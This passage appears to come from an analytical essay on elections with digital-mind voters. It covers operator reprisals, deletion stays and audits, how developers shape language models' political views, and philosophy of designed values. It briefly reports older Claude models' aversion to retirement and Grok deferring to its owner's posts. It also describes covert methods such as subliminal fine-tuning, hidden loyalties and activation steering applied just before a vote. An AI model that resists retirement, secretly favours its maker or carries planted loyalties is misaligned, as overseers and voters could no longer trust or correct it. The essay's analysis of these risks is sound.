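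Their proposal mainly restricts governments, so the law would also have to bind private operators. It would still need to bind governments during the stay, since they can switch off a model too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026.

Someone must still be able to stop a dangerous mind during an election. An independent reviewer, not the operator, should decide whether to suspend it. The suspended mind could still vote in a short session on an isolated host.

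For honest operators, the main cost is keeping minds they no longer want. Suppose a mind costs $1 an hour to run, and a firm would have switched off 100 minds on the first day of a 90-day stay. Running them for all 90 days would cost $216,000. Storing them and waking them for three days to catch up on the campaign and vote would cost about $7,200 plus storage, but they would miss most of the public debate.

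Some resets would be hard to classify. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to it, to protect against tampering. In an election, the earlier state might also veto a change of mind that came from an honest argument, which would give the operator an excuse to reset the voter to that state. The veto should therefore apply only to changes that somebody made directly to the software, not to what the voter learned from experience.

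A stay only delays reprisals, because the firm could still delete its opponents once the stay ended. Ballot secrecy would then protect voters whose votes the firm could not discover, but not those who had campaigned openly against it.

### Running time as a bribe or threat

An operator can put pressure on a voter without deleting it. Hanson expects wages for emulations to fall to within about four times the cost of their hardware, so many would have little saved. In his reply to Shulman, he imagines a copy agreeing beforehand to start life with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay. If the operator sets both the wage and the rent, it can end that copy's life by lowering the wage or raising the rent.

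The firm could also slow the voter down. A mind running at a tenth of its normal speed would have only three days' worth of thought in a 30-day campaign. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring. In the town, speed-weighted voting would let the firm win by slowing all its digital voters to less than half speed.

How well these threats work depends on how much a mind wants to continue. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) presents evidence that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. Fiora Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their maker. A creator would find it harder to threaten a voter that did not mind ending, but could still remove that voter just as easily.

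To weaken this control, operators could pay each voter's basic running costs in advance to an independent trustee. At $1 an hour, 90 days for the town's 1,000 digital voters would cost $2.16 million, and also covering the year after the vote would bring the total to about five times as much. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that if people could reproduce as fast as software, parents might have to post a bond for their children's needs before creating them. The United States Constitution gives federal judges a comparable protection by forbidding Congress to cut their pay while they are in office.

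The trustee must be able to spend the money with another host, or the firm could accept payment and still refuse to run the voter. The trustee would also have great power over the voters, so it should have no discretion to stop paying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue. With these rights, voters could own the fund and sue the trustee. The paper also warns that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power, making it easier for them to take over.

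A guaranteed minimum does not stop the firm from offering extra. Shulman and Bostrom point out that faster hardware gives a digital mind more subjective life in the same calendar time, so extra speed could be worth more to it than most bribes are to a person. Bans on vote-buying should therefore cover offers of running time. During the stay, the law could also require any speed change an operator makes to apply equally to all its voters. Extra copies need a stricter rule, because a firm that rewards a supporter with a copy that can register gains another vote as well as buying the first.

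### Restoring voters from a neutral backup

If an operator deleted a voter despite the stay, the commission could restart it from a backup held by a neutral host. The closest human rule is probably reinstatement, in which a court or tribunal gives unlawfully dismissed workers their jobs back. Similarly, provisional ballots let American voters cast a vote when they are wrongly missing from the register.

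Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a small, low-cost step. These backups would not be enough to restore an individual voter, because a thousand voters could share the same weights and differ only in their memories. Anthropic also holds the backups itself, and a voter would need one that its operator could not destroy.

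If the latest backup is old, the firm could reset voters' opinions by deleting them. Suppose the host saved every voter on the day the register closed, and the campaign then turned 100 of them against the firm. If the firm deleted those 100, the commission would restore them with their earlier opinions, and the firm would regain their votes. To prevent this, the host needs frequent backups. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time, so a daily backup should be affordable in the world he describes.

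The host, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could also run a backup to test how the voter would behave. To prevent this, the commission could encrypt the backups and divide the key between several institutions. It would also need to check the register against the minds still running, early enough to restore any missing voters, and withhold all totals until the restored voters had voted.

Some people would deny that the restored mind is the same voter. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that, in systems with a certain causal structure, restoring an earlier state may end one individual's history and begin a successor's. But Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind between computers can count as survival. Election law could let the restored mind use the original's vote without settling this question. It should still punish the deletion in full, so that an operator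 cannot use the existence of a backup as a defense.

### Auditing who is switched off

Auditors could check an operator's decisions for political bias by comparing the minds it switched off with a random selection. The table shows how well this would work in the town, where 60 per cent of the digital voters oppose the firm.

| Minds switched off | Opponents expected by chance | Opponents needed for the firm to win | Probability of at least that many by chance |
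|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 101 | 61 | 101 | Practically zero |
| 200 | 120 | 151 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 300 | 180 | 201 | About 1 in 500 |
| 400 | 240 | 251 | About 1 in 12 |
| 500 | 300 | 301 | Almost 1 in 2 |

An audit would easily catch a firm that deleted 101 opponents and nobody else, but it would probably miss one that switched off 400 minds, including 11 more opponents than expected. The more minds an operator routinely switches off, the more easily it can hide politically motivated shutdowns among the rest.

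As a rough test for discrimination in hiring, American employment regulators usually treat it as a warning sign if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. This test would be far too lenient for an election. If the firm deleted 101 opponents and no supporters, it would pass, because it would keep 83 per cent of its opponents and 100 per cent of its supporters.

Auditors would also need to know the missing voters' opinions. The commission could ask each voter privately at registration, but this would create the list of opponents that the firm wants. A forgetting inspector on a neutral host could instead examine the missing voters' backups and report only the totals, though an audit after the election could not restore lost votes.

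### When deletion is ordinary business

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that nobody can tell a political deletion from a commercial one. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make operators erase obsolete minds very often and replace them with more productive ones. Companies already retire AI models to save money. The Decoder reports that Anthropic usually shuts down older models entirely because its operating costs rise roughly in line with the number it offers. A firm that wanted to remove an opponent would therefore nearly always have a believable commercial reason.

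Courts have faced a similar problem with election rules that seem neutral. *Private Again* (2026) lists several American cases about voter ID laws. In 2014, one federal appeals court held that an unequal effect alone did not make a voting rule unlawful under the Voting Rights Act. But in 2016, a second found that the Texas law had a discriminatory effect on minority voters, and a third found that North Carolina's legislature had intended to discriminate.

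If the commission had to prove intent, it would usually lose to a firm with a genuine business reason. It might do better if the manager who chose the minds was also digital, since Hanson expects courts to use archived copies of digital minds to establish what they knew and intended. If the commission only had to show unequal effects, it would sometimes punish honest firms for bad luck.

The objection is right about individual deletions, but a stay on deletion applies whether the operator wants to save money or win the vote. It need not stop all routine deletion, since short-lived copies that never registered to vote could still be deleted as planned.

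Outside the stay, the commission could require operators to publish their retirement plans well in advance. Where many minds do the same job, the commission could choose by lottery which to retire. The lottery would stop an operator from singling out its opponents. But the operator could no longer choose to keep its best workers, and it could still win the vote by retiring most of its digital voters.

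The commission could limit that last tactic by ordering a new vote whenever the number of missing voters exceeded the winning margin. No one would have to prove why they were missing. But a firm that expected to lose by 100 votes could then delete 101 voters to cancel the result, so the commission should first try to restore the missing voters and let them vote.

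## What developers can already build into a model's political views

A creator that could build voters to agree with it would not need to delete opponents. Nobody has built such voters, but developers can already change how language models answer political questions, and researchers have measured how well several methods work. Their results do not show that the models are voters or that they hold the opinions they express.

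### Choosing what a model reads

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of examples to turn it into a useful assistant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines both stages for OLMo 3, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect.

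About 5.4 per cent of the pretraining material was political, compared with 2.46 per cent of the post-training material, but the post-training material was more one-sided. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining collections, and 4.47 and 6.29 to one in two post-training sets. The correlation between the political stance of the data and the model's answers was 0.91 after pretraining and 0.96 after the first round of post-training.

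The figures suggest that much of a model's political leaning is in place before the developer starts turning it into an assistant, so a creator who never thinks about politics may still produce a mind with political leanings. To show that the data caused the answers, someone would have to train the same model on different data.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. They trained one version on right-leaning answers, which favoured free markets and fiscal restraint, and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. All the answers were in dry academic prose and passed automatic checks for harmful content.

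The researchers then asked about subjects missing from the training, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another AI model rate how far left or right each answer was. They repeated this with smaller sets of examples that a business might use.

| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
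| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.13 to the left |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | 0.15 to the left |

The business examples were about topics like pricing strategy and revenue forecasts, so a company could give its models a political leaning by accident. Multiple-choice questions, which needed no AI judge, showed the same pattern.

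The effect was much smaller in some tests. On a set of questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score was 0.05 before training, 0.01 after training on right-leaning economics and 0.07 after training on left-leaning economics. Google's smaller Gemma-3 12B shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left on the unrelated topics.

Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with showing GPT-4.1 five of the examples before each question. Showing the examples produced most of the same shift on economics but usually much less on other topics, so fine-tuning seems to do more than make the model imitate the examples.

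A model can even pick up a preference from data that has no visible connection to that preference. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new parameters to the model and leaves the original ones unchanged.

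If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training without LoRA, though a dishonest developer could choose it deliberately. A fondness for owls is very different from loyalty to a party. Still, an election inspector who read every training example might find nothing political and misjudge the resulting model. Researchers also study hidden loyalties, in which a model would secretly favour a particular person or organisation.

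### Rewarding the preferred answer

Developers can also score a model's answers and train it to give more like those that scored well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company has used this method since early 2024 to reward Claude for matching written descriptions of its character. One description has Claude trying to answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal.

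In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge rates each answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a 3 gets the highest reward. The judge also scores helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer gets no reward, so the model can't succeed by dodging the question. The resulting model treated the two sides more consistently than every leading model in the comparison, in both tone and helpfulness.

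A developer could make the same model partisan by giving the highest reward to a 1 or a 5. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) sets up a similar experiment. A scoring system measures how far conservative arguments outweigh liberal ones in each of several answers, then picks the most conservative or the most liberal answer, depending on a setting. A model then trains on the chosen answers. The questions and training settings stay the same, which isolates the effect of the scoring system's choices.

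### Written instructions and the case of Grok

The easiest method is a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested something similar by giving seven open models descriptions of 200,000 invented people to imitate. The models then took the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on one economic and one social scale. Larger models moved further from their usual positions than smaller ones. More capable models may therefore be easier to redirect, at least in role play.

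The best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WUSF (2025) reports that Musk was unhappy with this answer and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to assume that some media information was biased.

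xAI could change Grok's answers overnight, but not always in the direction its owner wanted. To measure the overall change, The New York Times put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation to Grok, using system prompts that xAI had written at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

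That same month Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that xAI made its latest changes after Grok gave several answers that frustrated Musk and his supporters.

SpaceDaily reported in July 2025 that Grok 4, when asked whether to colonise Mars, first looked up Musk's posts and then gave his opinion as its main answer. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it studied the polls, searched Musk's posts and noted that the latest ones did not mention the election. xAI later said that Grok had been trying to match the company's likely view, and changed its instructions. If a voter had this habit, a patron could change its vote by posting a new opinion, without retraining it.

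Operators can also give a model instructions. Anthropic's standards for political balance apply to its own products, but businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values.

### Adjusting activations while the model runs

An operator that can read a model's activations can also change them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method of persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers helped to develop in 2025. They ran a model with instructions to show a trait and again with instructions to avoid it, then subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

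*v* = average with the trait − average without it

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations as it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. The researchers worked mainly with malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts, in two small open models.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a related method to politics. The researchers first measured the leanings of seven models in 14 languages. They found that they could push answers towards a chosen ideology in several languages, without retraining the models, by shifting the output of selected attention heads, the parts of the model that Kim and colleagues probed for political perspective. The shift was consistent when they reworded the questions.

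This would be a convenient way to steal a digital vote, because the operator could apply the adjustment just before the voter marked its ballot and remove it a minute later, leaving the voter's stored values unchanged. Voting on a neutral host would prevent this, because the operator would not control the activations there. But the voter would still bring any preference that came from fine-tuning.

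### How developers measure political balance

Most large developers say they want their models to be politically balanced. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where a lower score means less bias, based on personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, and language that dismissed or inflamed the user's views.

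OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models had cut bias by about 30 per cent. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, though the figure is low partly because people rarely ask about politics. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

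Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one issue from opposite political sides, and a model does well if it helps equally with both requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, so Anthropic checked its grades against GPT-5's, which agreed 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic tested the Claude models using a system prompt with instructions to be balanced but tested GPT-5 without a system prompt, and it acknowledges that such differences can affect the scores.

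Both tests measure single answers. In June 2026 the company Vetto published a test of whether models stay neutral through conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which an AI system plays a user who pushes the model to commit to a political position.

| Developer | Even-handed in single answers (Anthropic, 2025) | Passed in long conversations (Vetto, 2026) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
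| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |

The columns cover different versions and use different standards, so the gap between them does not measure how much neutrality a model loses during a conversation. But a model that gives a balanced first answer may not stay balanced for long, and a political campaign resembles the second test more than the first.

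The graders can also disagree about what counts as balanced. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but ignored the request. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, describes an outside analysis of six chatbots in which some showed a clearer partisan slant than others.

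All of these tests are flawed for an electoral commission's purposes because they reward a model for keeping its opinions out of its answers, whereas a voter has to choose. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the training that makes a model sound neutral is shallow and leaves the partisan structure underneath intact. A digital mind could write balanced essays on a referendum and still vote the way its creator wants every time.

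### Governments as customers

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), this was the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

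The order forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If it breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, it may have to pay for the model's removal.

The order gives only one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) objects that the order defines bias by pointing to the government's own position on disputed issues. This is a strong objection because a government that can define neutrality can also describe its opponents' views as bias. In the order's favour, it applies only to what the government buys and advises caution about regulating the private market. But a developer that sells the same model to all its customers may prefer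 to make the change for everyone.

The detailed rules followed in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Every seller of a language model must provide basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

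Departments have since written the rules into their contracts. The Department of Energy did so in May 2026 with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October supplied standard contract language and described compliance as mandatory. The argument over who shapes these models continues. In a speech on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused developers of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance seemed to exempt Musk, the only owner who had already been caught doing this.

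Disclosure rules like these would expose a creator that wrote its politics into a system prompt. They would probably miss a political leaning that came from 62 answers about business finance, since nothing in the documents would look political. The memo also advises agencies not to demand a model's weights when they can avoid it. Without the weights, inspectors cannot search the model's activations themselves.

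### Where control is still poor

Developers' control over political views is far from exact, partly because it is hard to determine what a model's views are. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that both prompt wording and fine-tuning changed models' scores, and that the effect of fine-tuning depended on the wording. In the study of 14 languages, models gave their most left-libertarian answers in English. A creator that checked its voters' opinions with one set of questions could therefore mispredict their votes on a ballot worded differently.

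Narrow training also has side effects. When Graham and colleagues asked their right-leaning economics model open questions about social groups, such as what it thought about Black people, 28 per cent of its answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that probed for hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that probed for hard-left ones. The training seems to have made the model less restrained in general, as well as moving it to the right. The right-leaning models also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road.

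Training a model to be balanced can still shift its views. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately balanced answers about economics ended up to the right of the original. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant training substantially reduced the right-leaning model's shift, leaving a clear difference on only two of ten topics. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten.

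Side effects of this kind might expose a creator, because a voter that volunteers racist opinions will attract attention, but they do less to protect the result. In the town's referendum, the firm needs a net gain of 51 digital votes. Suppose it retrains all 1,000 digital voters and the change works badly, converting 15 per cent of the 600 opponents (90 voters) but driving away 5 per cent of the 400 supporters (20 voters). The firm still makes a net gain of 70 votes and wins by 5,020 to 4,980.

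If the voters were nearly identical, a change that failed on one would probably fail on the rest, so the outcome would be closer to all or nothing. But the firm could avoid that risk on polling day by trying several versions of the training on copies beforehand and using the one that worked.

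## Judging whether a voter with designed values is independent

Suppose the firm's retraining works. One of its digital voters goes to a neutral host, reads the proposal and votes Yes with nobody watching. It votes Yes because it favours the proposal, and it favours the proposal because the firm retrained it to. The firm has neither paid nor threatened the voter, which would vote the same way if the firm went bankrupt.

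The secret ballot, the ban on vote-buying and the stay on deletions have no effect on this vote, because it is under no outside pressure. The definition of voter independence does not clearly settle whether the voter is independent, since a designed preference can express both the voter's own judgement and a patron's will.

Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades, mostly when discussing genetic engineering, free will and robot servants. Few had elections in mind, so deciding whether a creator wronged the voter may not settle whether the vote is independent.

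### Why a sincere vote might still be the creator's

The German philosopher Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, objects to parents choosing their children's traits by genetic engineering, except to prevent serious disease. Ambitious parents who press their aims on a child through upbringing have to communicate, which involves giving reasons, so a teenager can argue back and an adult can later reject the upbringing. The child can't respond to a genetic choice in this way. Habermas worries that people who discovered such a design would no longer see themselves as the "undivided author" of their own lives.

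He concedes that a child who adopts the parents' aim as its own will not feel alienated by it, and that a designed talent for music may then differ little from a family tradition of playing. The objection depends on children who disagree with the design, a possibility parents cannot rule out. The creator of a digital mind perhaps could rule it out, so this part of the argument weakens as the creator's control increases, which is an odd result if control is the worry.

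Habermas's other argument does not have this problem. Children grow up and stop depending on their parents, but a designed person can never change places with the designer. He thinks law and morality among equals require every dependence on another person to be reversible, at least in principle. Elections rest on a similar idea of equality. Software is easier to rewrite than genes, so a digital mind might one day undo its own design, but only if it wanted to and its operator let it.

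Some critics accuse Habermas of assuming that genes determine character. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that these critics misread his argument as a claim about how well genetic engineering works. In any case, the criticism matters less for digital minds, because their creators might be able to determine a preference.

Other arguments use stories about manipulation. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) retells one by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious, but she is thriving in her own way. Then the dean hypnotises Beth to make her more like Ann. The two women now have much the same psychology, but it seems natural to say that only Ann is autonomous. If so, autonomy depends on how people came to have their values as well as on what those values are.

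Beth had her own values before the dean replaced them, whereas a designed voter had no earlier values to replace. Mele's later "zygote" case removes this difference. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the person who grows from it will perform a particular act 30 years later. He grows up, thinks carefully and performs the act for reasons he accepts. The designed voter's case is the same, with the firm in place of the goddess and a Yes vote in place of the act.

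The philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a case in which a man called Plum commits a murder. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programme him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trains him, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Plum acts on his own desires each time. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so if the manipulated Plum is not responsible, neither is the ordinary one.

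An election designer can't do much with that conclusion, because it would apply to human voters too. One response is to accept that the goddess's creation is as free as anyone else. Another is to say that her intention makes a difference. This second response is hard to defend as a claim about his freedom, since he would be the same inside if the egg had formed by chance. It is easier to defend as a claim about elections, because a patron who designs a voter has a stake in the referendum, and no one would have designed him with that stake if the egg had formed by chance.

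### Willing servants and manufactured consent

Bales argues that people would impair an AI's autonomy by creating it as a willing servant, which wants only to serve humans. Such an AI would want to vacuum a room only because a human wanted the room clean. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, though the wife, unlike the AI, has some other desires. In Bales's view, someone who always looks to another person's wishes before forming their own lacks self-respect and hardly governs themselves.

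In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler who endorses whatever political views his owner holds and changes them when his owner does. Giving Robo-Jeeves a vote would in practice give his owner a second vote.

Unlike Jeeves, a designed voter might have its own friends, work and interests, along with one opinion about planning permits that the firm put there. Bales accepts that a creator can ensure an AI serves humans to some extent without impairing its autonomy. But he thinks a creator does impair a mind's autonomy if it gives the mind its desires, whatever they are, because they serve the creator. By that standard, even the single opinion about permits could impair the voter's autonomy. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and partly on their relations with others, and he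 acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial.

A more political objection compares the creator to a totalitarian state. Such a state teaches small children that loyalty to the leader is natural and that serving the party will make them happy, then cites their devotion as evidence of consent. Supporters of democracy reject this evidence because the state that benefits from the loyalty also produced it. A creator that builds loyal voters does much the same thing and may do it more thoroughly, since people raised under such regimes sometimes keep private doubts and later act on them. On this view, a country could be democratic toward humans but authoritarian toward digital minds.

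The comparison with totalitarian education fits Jeeves better than the voter with one planted opinion, because such education tries to shape a whole life. But it also raises a point missing from the other arguments. Consent normally justifies power because the people subject to that power could have refused. If the creator decides in advance that nobody will refuse, agreement is no check on the creator's power.

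### Why the values might be the voter's own

Shulman and Bostrom discuss these questions to work out whether people could permissibly build digital minds that support certain rights for humans, who might soon be a minority. They take seriously the concern that precise control over a new mind's inclinations is wrong in itself. But they point out that parents who leave their child's genes alone still get a child, whereas a programmer may have no such default, because any choice of training data or objectives gives the mind some preferences. Since the programmer has to choose, it may be reasonable to choose preferences with better consequences.

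They also note that a person engineered to want something might have deeper inclinations that conflict with that desire. She might feel terribly guilty about disappointing her parents, or part of her personality might remain suppressed. A creator might avoid such conflicts in a digital mind by making the mind more unified, or by adding the preference so lightly that it causes none.

Because a digital mind has no default values, somebody must choose them, but that doesn't mean the firm should do so when it has a stake in the referendum. Electoral districts have no natural boundaries either, and for that reason many countries have an independent commission draw them. The voter benefits from having no inner conflict, but this also leaves no contrary preference for a secret ballot to protect, whereas Chile's estate workers apparently had one.

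The purpose of the design matters too. Habermas allows genetic intervention to prevent extreme evils because the future person would probably agree to it. By the same reasoning, a creator could build in an aversion to cruelty, since almost any mind would accept it on reflection. The creator might also be justified in building in support for basic human rights, but not support for the firm's proposal. The firm would have a strong incentive, however, to describe its proposal as a matter of basic rights.

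In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends designed minds more broadly. He thinks altering an existing person's desires so that they want to serve is clearly wrong, but he defends building a new person who wants to do laundry from the start. He argues that if this person is capable of autonomy, letting them do laundry respects their ends, and if they are not, giving them laundry wrongs them no more than it wrongs a washing machine. Only the first case is relevant here, because a mind incapable of autonomy would be unlikely to qualify for a vote.

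In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine that can make a person to almost any specification. One button makes an exact duplicate of a human with an unusually strong love of mathematics, whom natural selection might produce millions of years from now. He argues that if the evolved human would be free, the identical duplicate must be free as well. Everyone starts life with desires they did not choose. Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on his desire for food, and a designed person might overcome a designed desire in the same way.

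Petersen also argues that the creator has not harmed the mind whose desires it designed. A mind with other desires would have been a different mind, so this one has lost nothing. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. He cites a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child would prefer that life to none. Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is ethically fishy.

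The other voters in an election may have a complaint even if the designed mind does not. They existed before the firm built its supporters, and those supporters' votes make them lose a referendum they would otherwise have won. Officials reject a forged ballot paper because of where it came from, even if it is physically identical to a genuine one. The comparison is unfair to the designed voter, who has done nothing dishonest, but it shows why Petersen's duplicate could be as free as anyone else and still give its maker too much power over the result.

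### Comparing design with upbringing

Nobody chooses their own upbringing, and parents often pass on their politics. In a Pew Research Center survey, 81 per cent of Republican parents and 89 per cent of Democratic parents had a teenager who leaned towards the same party. The political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi found a looser match among American high-school seniors in 1965. About 59 per cent shared their parents' broad position as Democrats, Republicans or independents, and only about 7 per cent supported the opposite party.

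Parents may not have caused all of this agreement, because families also share neighbourhoods, incomes and churches. Still, it would be strange to call a digital mind dependent merely because it agreed with its creator. In the town, only 40 per cent of the digital voters support the firm, so if influence is measured by agreement, the firm has much less of it than an ordinary parent.

However, agreement is a poor measure of power, because different parents favor different sides. Suppose 1,000 young voters have parents who are evenly divided, and each parent makes their child 30 percentage points more likely to vote the parent's way. The effects cancel out, and neither side gains votes. If a single creator makes 1,000 digital minds only 6 points more likely to vote its way, it gains 60 votes, even though it influences each voter much less than the parents do.

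Schools offer a closer comparison, because a government can push a whole generation in one direction. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new school curriculum province by province, explicitly to shape students' political views. The economist Davide Cantoni and co-authors surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new textbooks with those who had used the old ones, accounting for differences between provinces and year groups. The new curriculum led students to trust government officials more, changed their views on democracy and made them more sceptical of free markets.

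The study surveyed students at one elite university, so the effect on other young people's behaviour may have been different. But it shows that a central authority can change political attitudes through ordinary education. The students had also heard from parents, friends and books the government had not written, whereas a digital mind might have heard only from its creator.

Comparing design with upbringing can also cast doubt on upbringing. Metapsychology's review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* raises the objection that parents may already put a small child through years of intensive tennis practice that leave it unprepared for anything else. According to the review, Habermas accepts that if genetic engineering is wrong because it closes off a child's future, such training is wrong too. Influence during childhood is therefore not automatically justified, though it is easier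 to accept when it comes from many people and the child can later reject it.

### Room to develop other values

Schwitzgebel and Garza turn these ideas into design rules. Under their Self-Respect Design Policy, creators should give any AI that deserves human-level moral consideration an appropriate sense of its own worth. Creating Jeeves would violate this policy, because he would make himself miserable forever to give his owner a little more joy. Under their Value-Openness Design Policy, creators should give an AI that can reflect on its values enough time and opportunity to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

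Schwitzgebel and Garza explain the second policy with two space probes. Sun Probe wakes up already wanting to fly into the Sun on a fatal scientific mission, and sets off at once. Second Probe starts with childish values, goes to school, hears other views and eventually chooses to become a solar scientist. It then makes the same flight for the same reasons. The probes may end up identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chose more autonomously. They do not claim that Sun Probe has no freedom at all.

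A voter could similarly start with its creator's opinions and make them its own by comparing them with others. Its values would still have come from its creator, just as many of a child's values come from its parents. The freedom to do this would also make the voter harder to predict. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that such AIs could be less useful and more dangerous, and they leave open whether creators should let them settle on abhorrent values. They suggest that the wisest choice might be never to build minds that deserve this much freedom.

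### Four tests of independence

These arguments suggest four ways to test a voter with designed values.

| Test | Evidence needed | How a creator could pass in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: did the creator choose the value to benefit itself? | Training data, design records and staff messages | Pick minds that already agree instead of changing any |
| Revision: can the voter give up the value after reflection? | Trials with enough time and strong opposing arguments | Build a mind that reconsiders often but nearly always returns to the same view |
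| Reasons: does the voter respond to reasons that go against the creator's interest? | Pairs of questions that differ only in who benefits, and new evidence against the proposal | Build in a general principle that usually favours the creator |
| Exposure: has the voter met influences outside the creator's control? | Independent records of what it read and whom it spoke to | Allow every source but build in distrust of critics |

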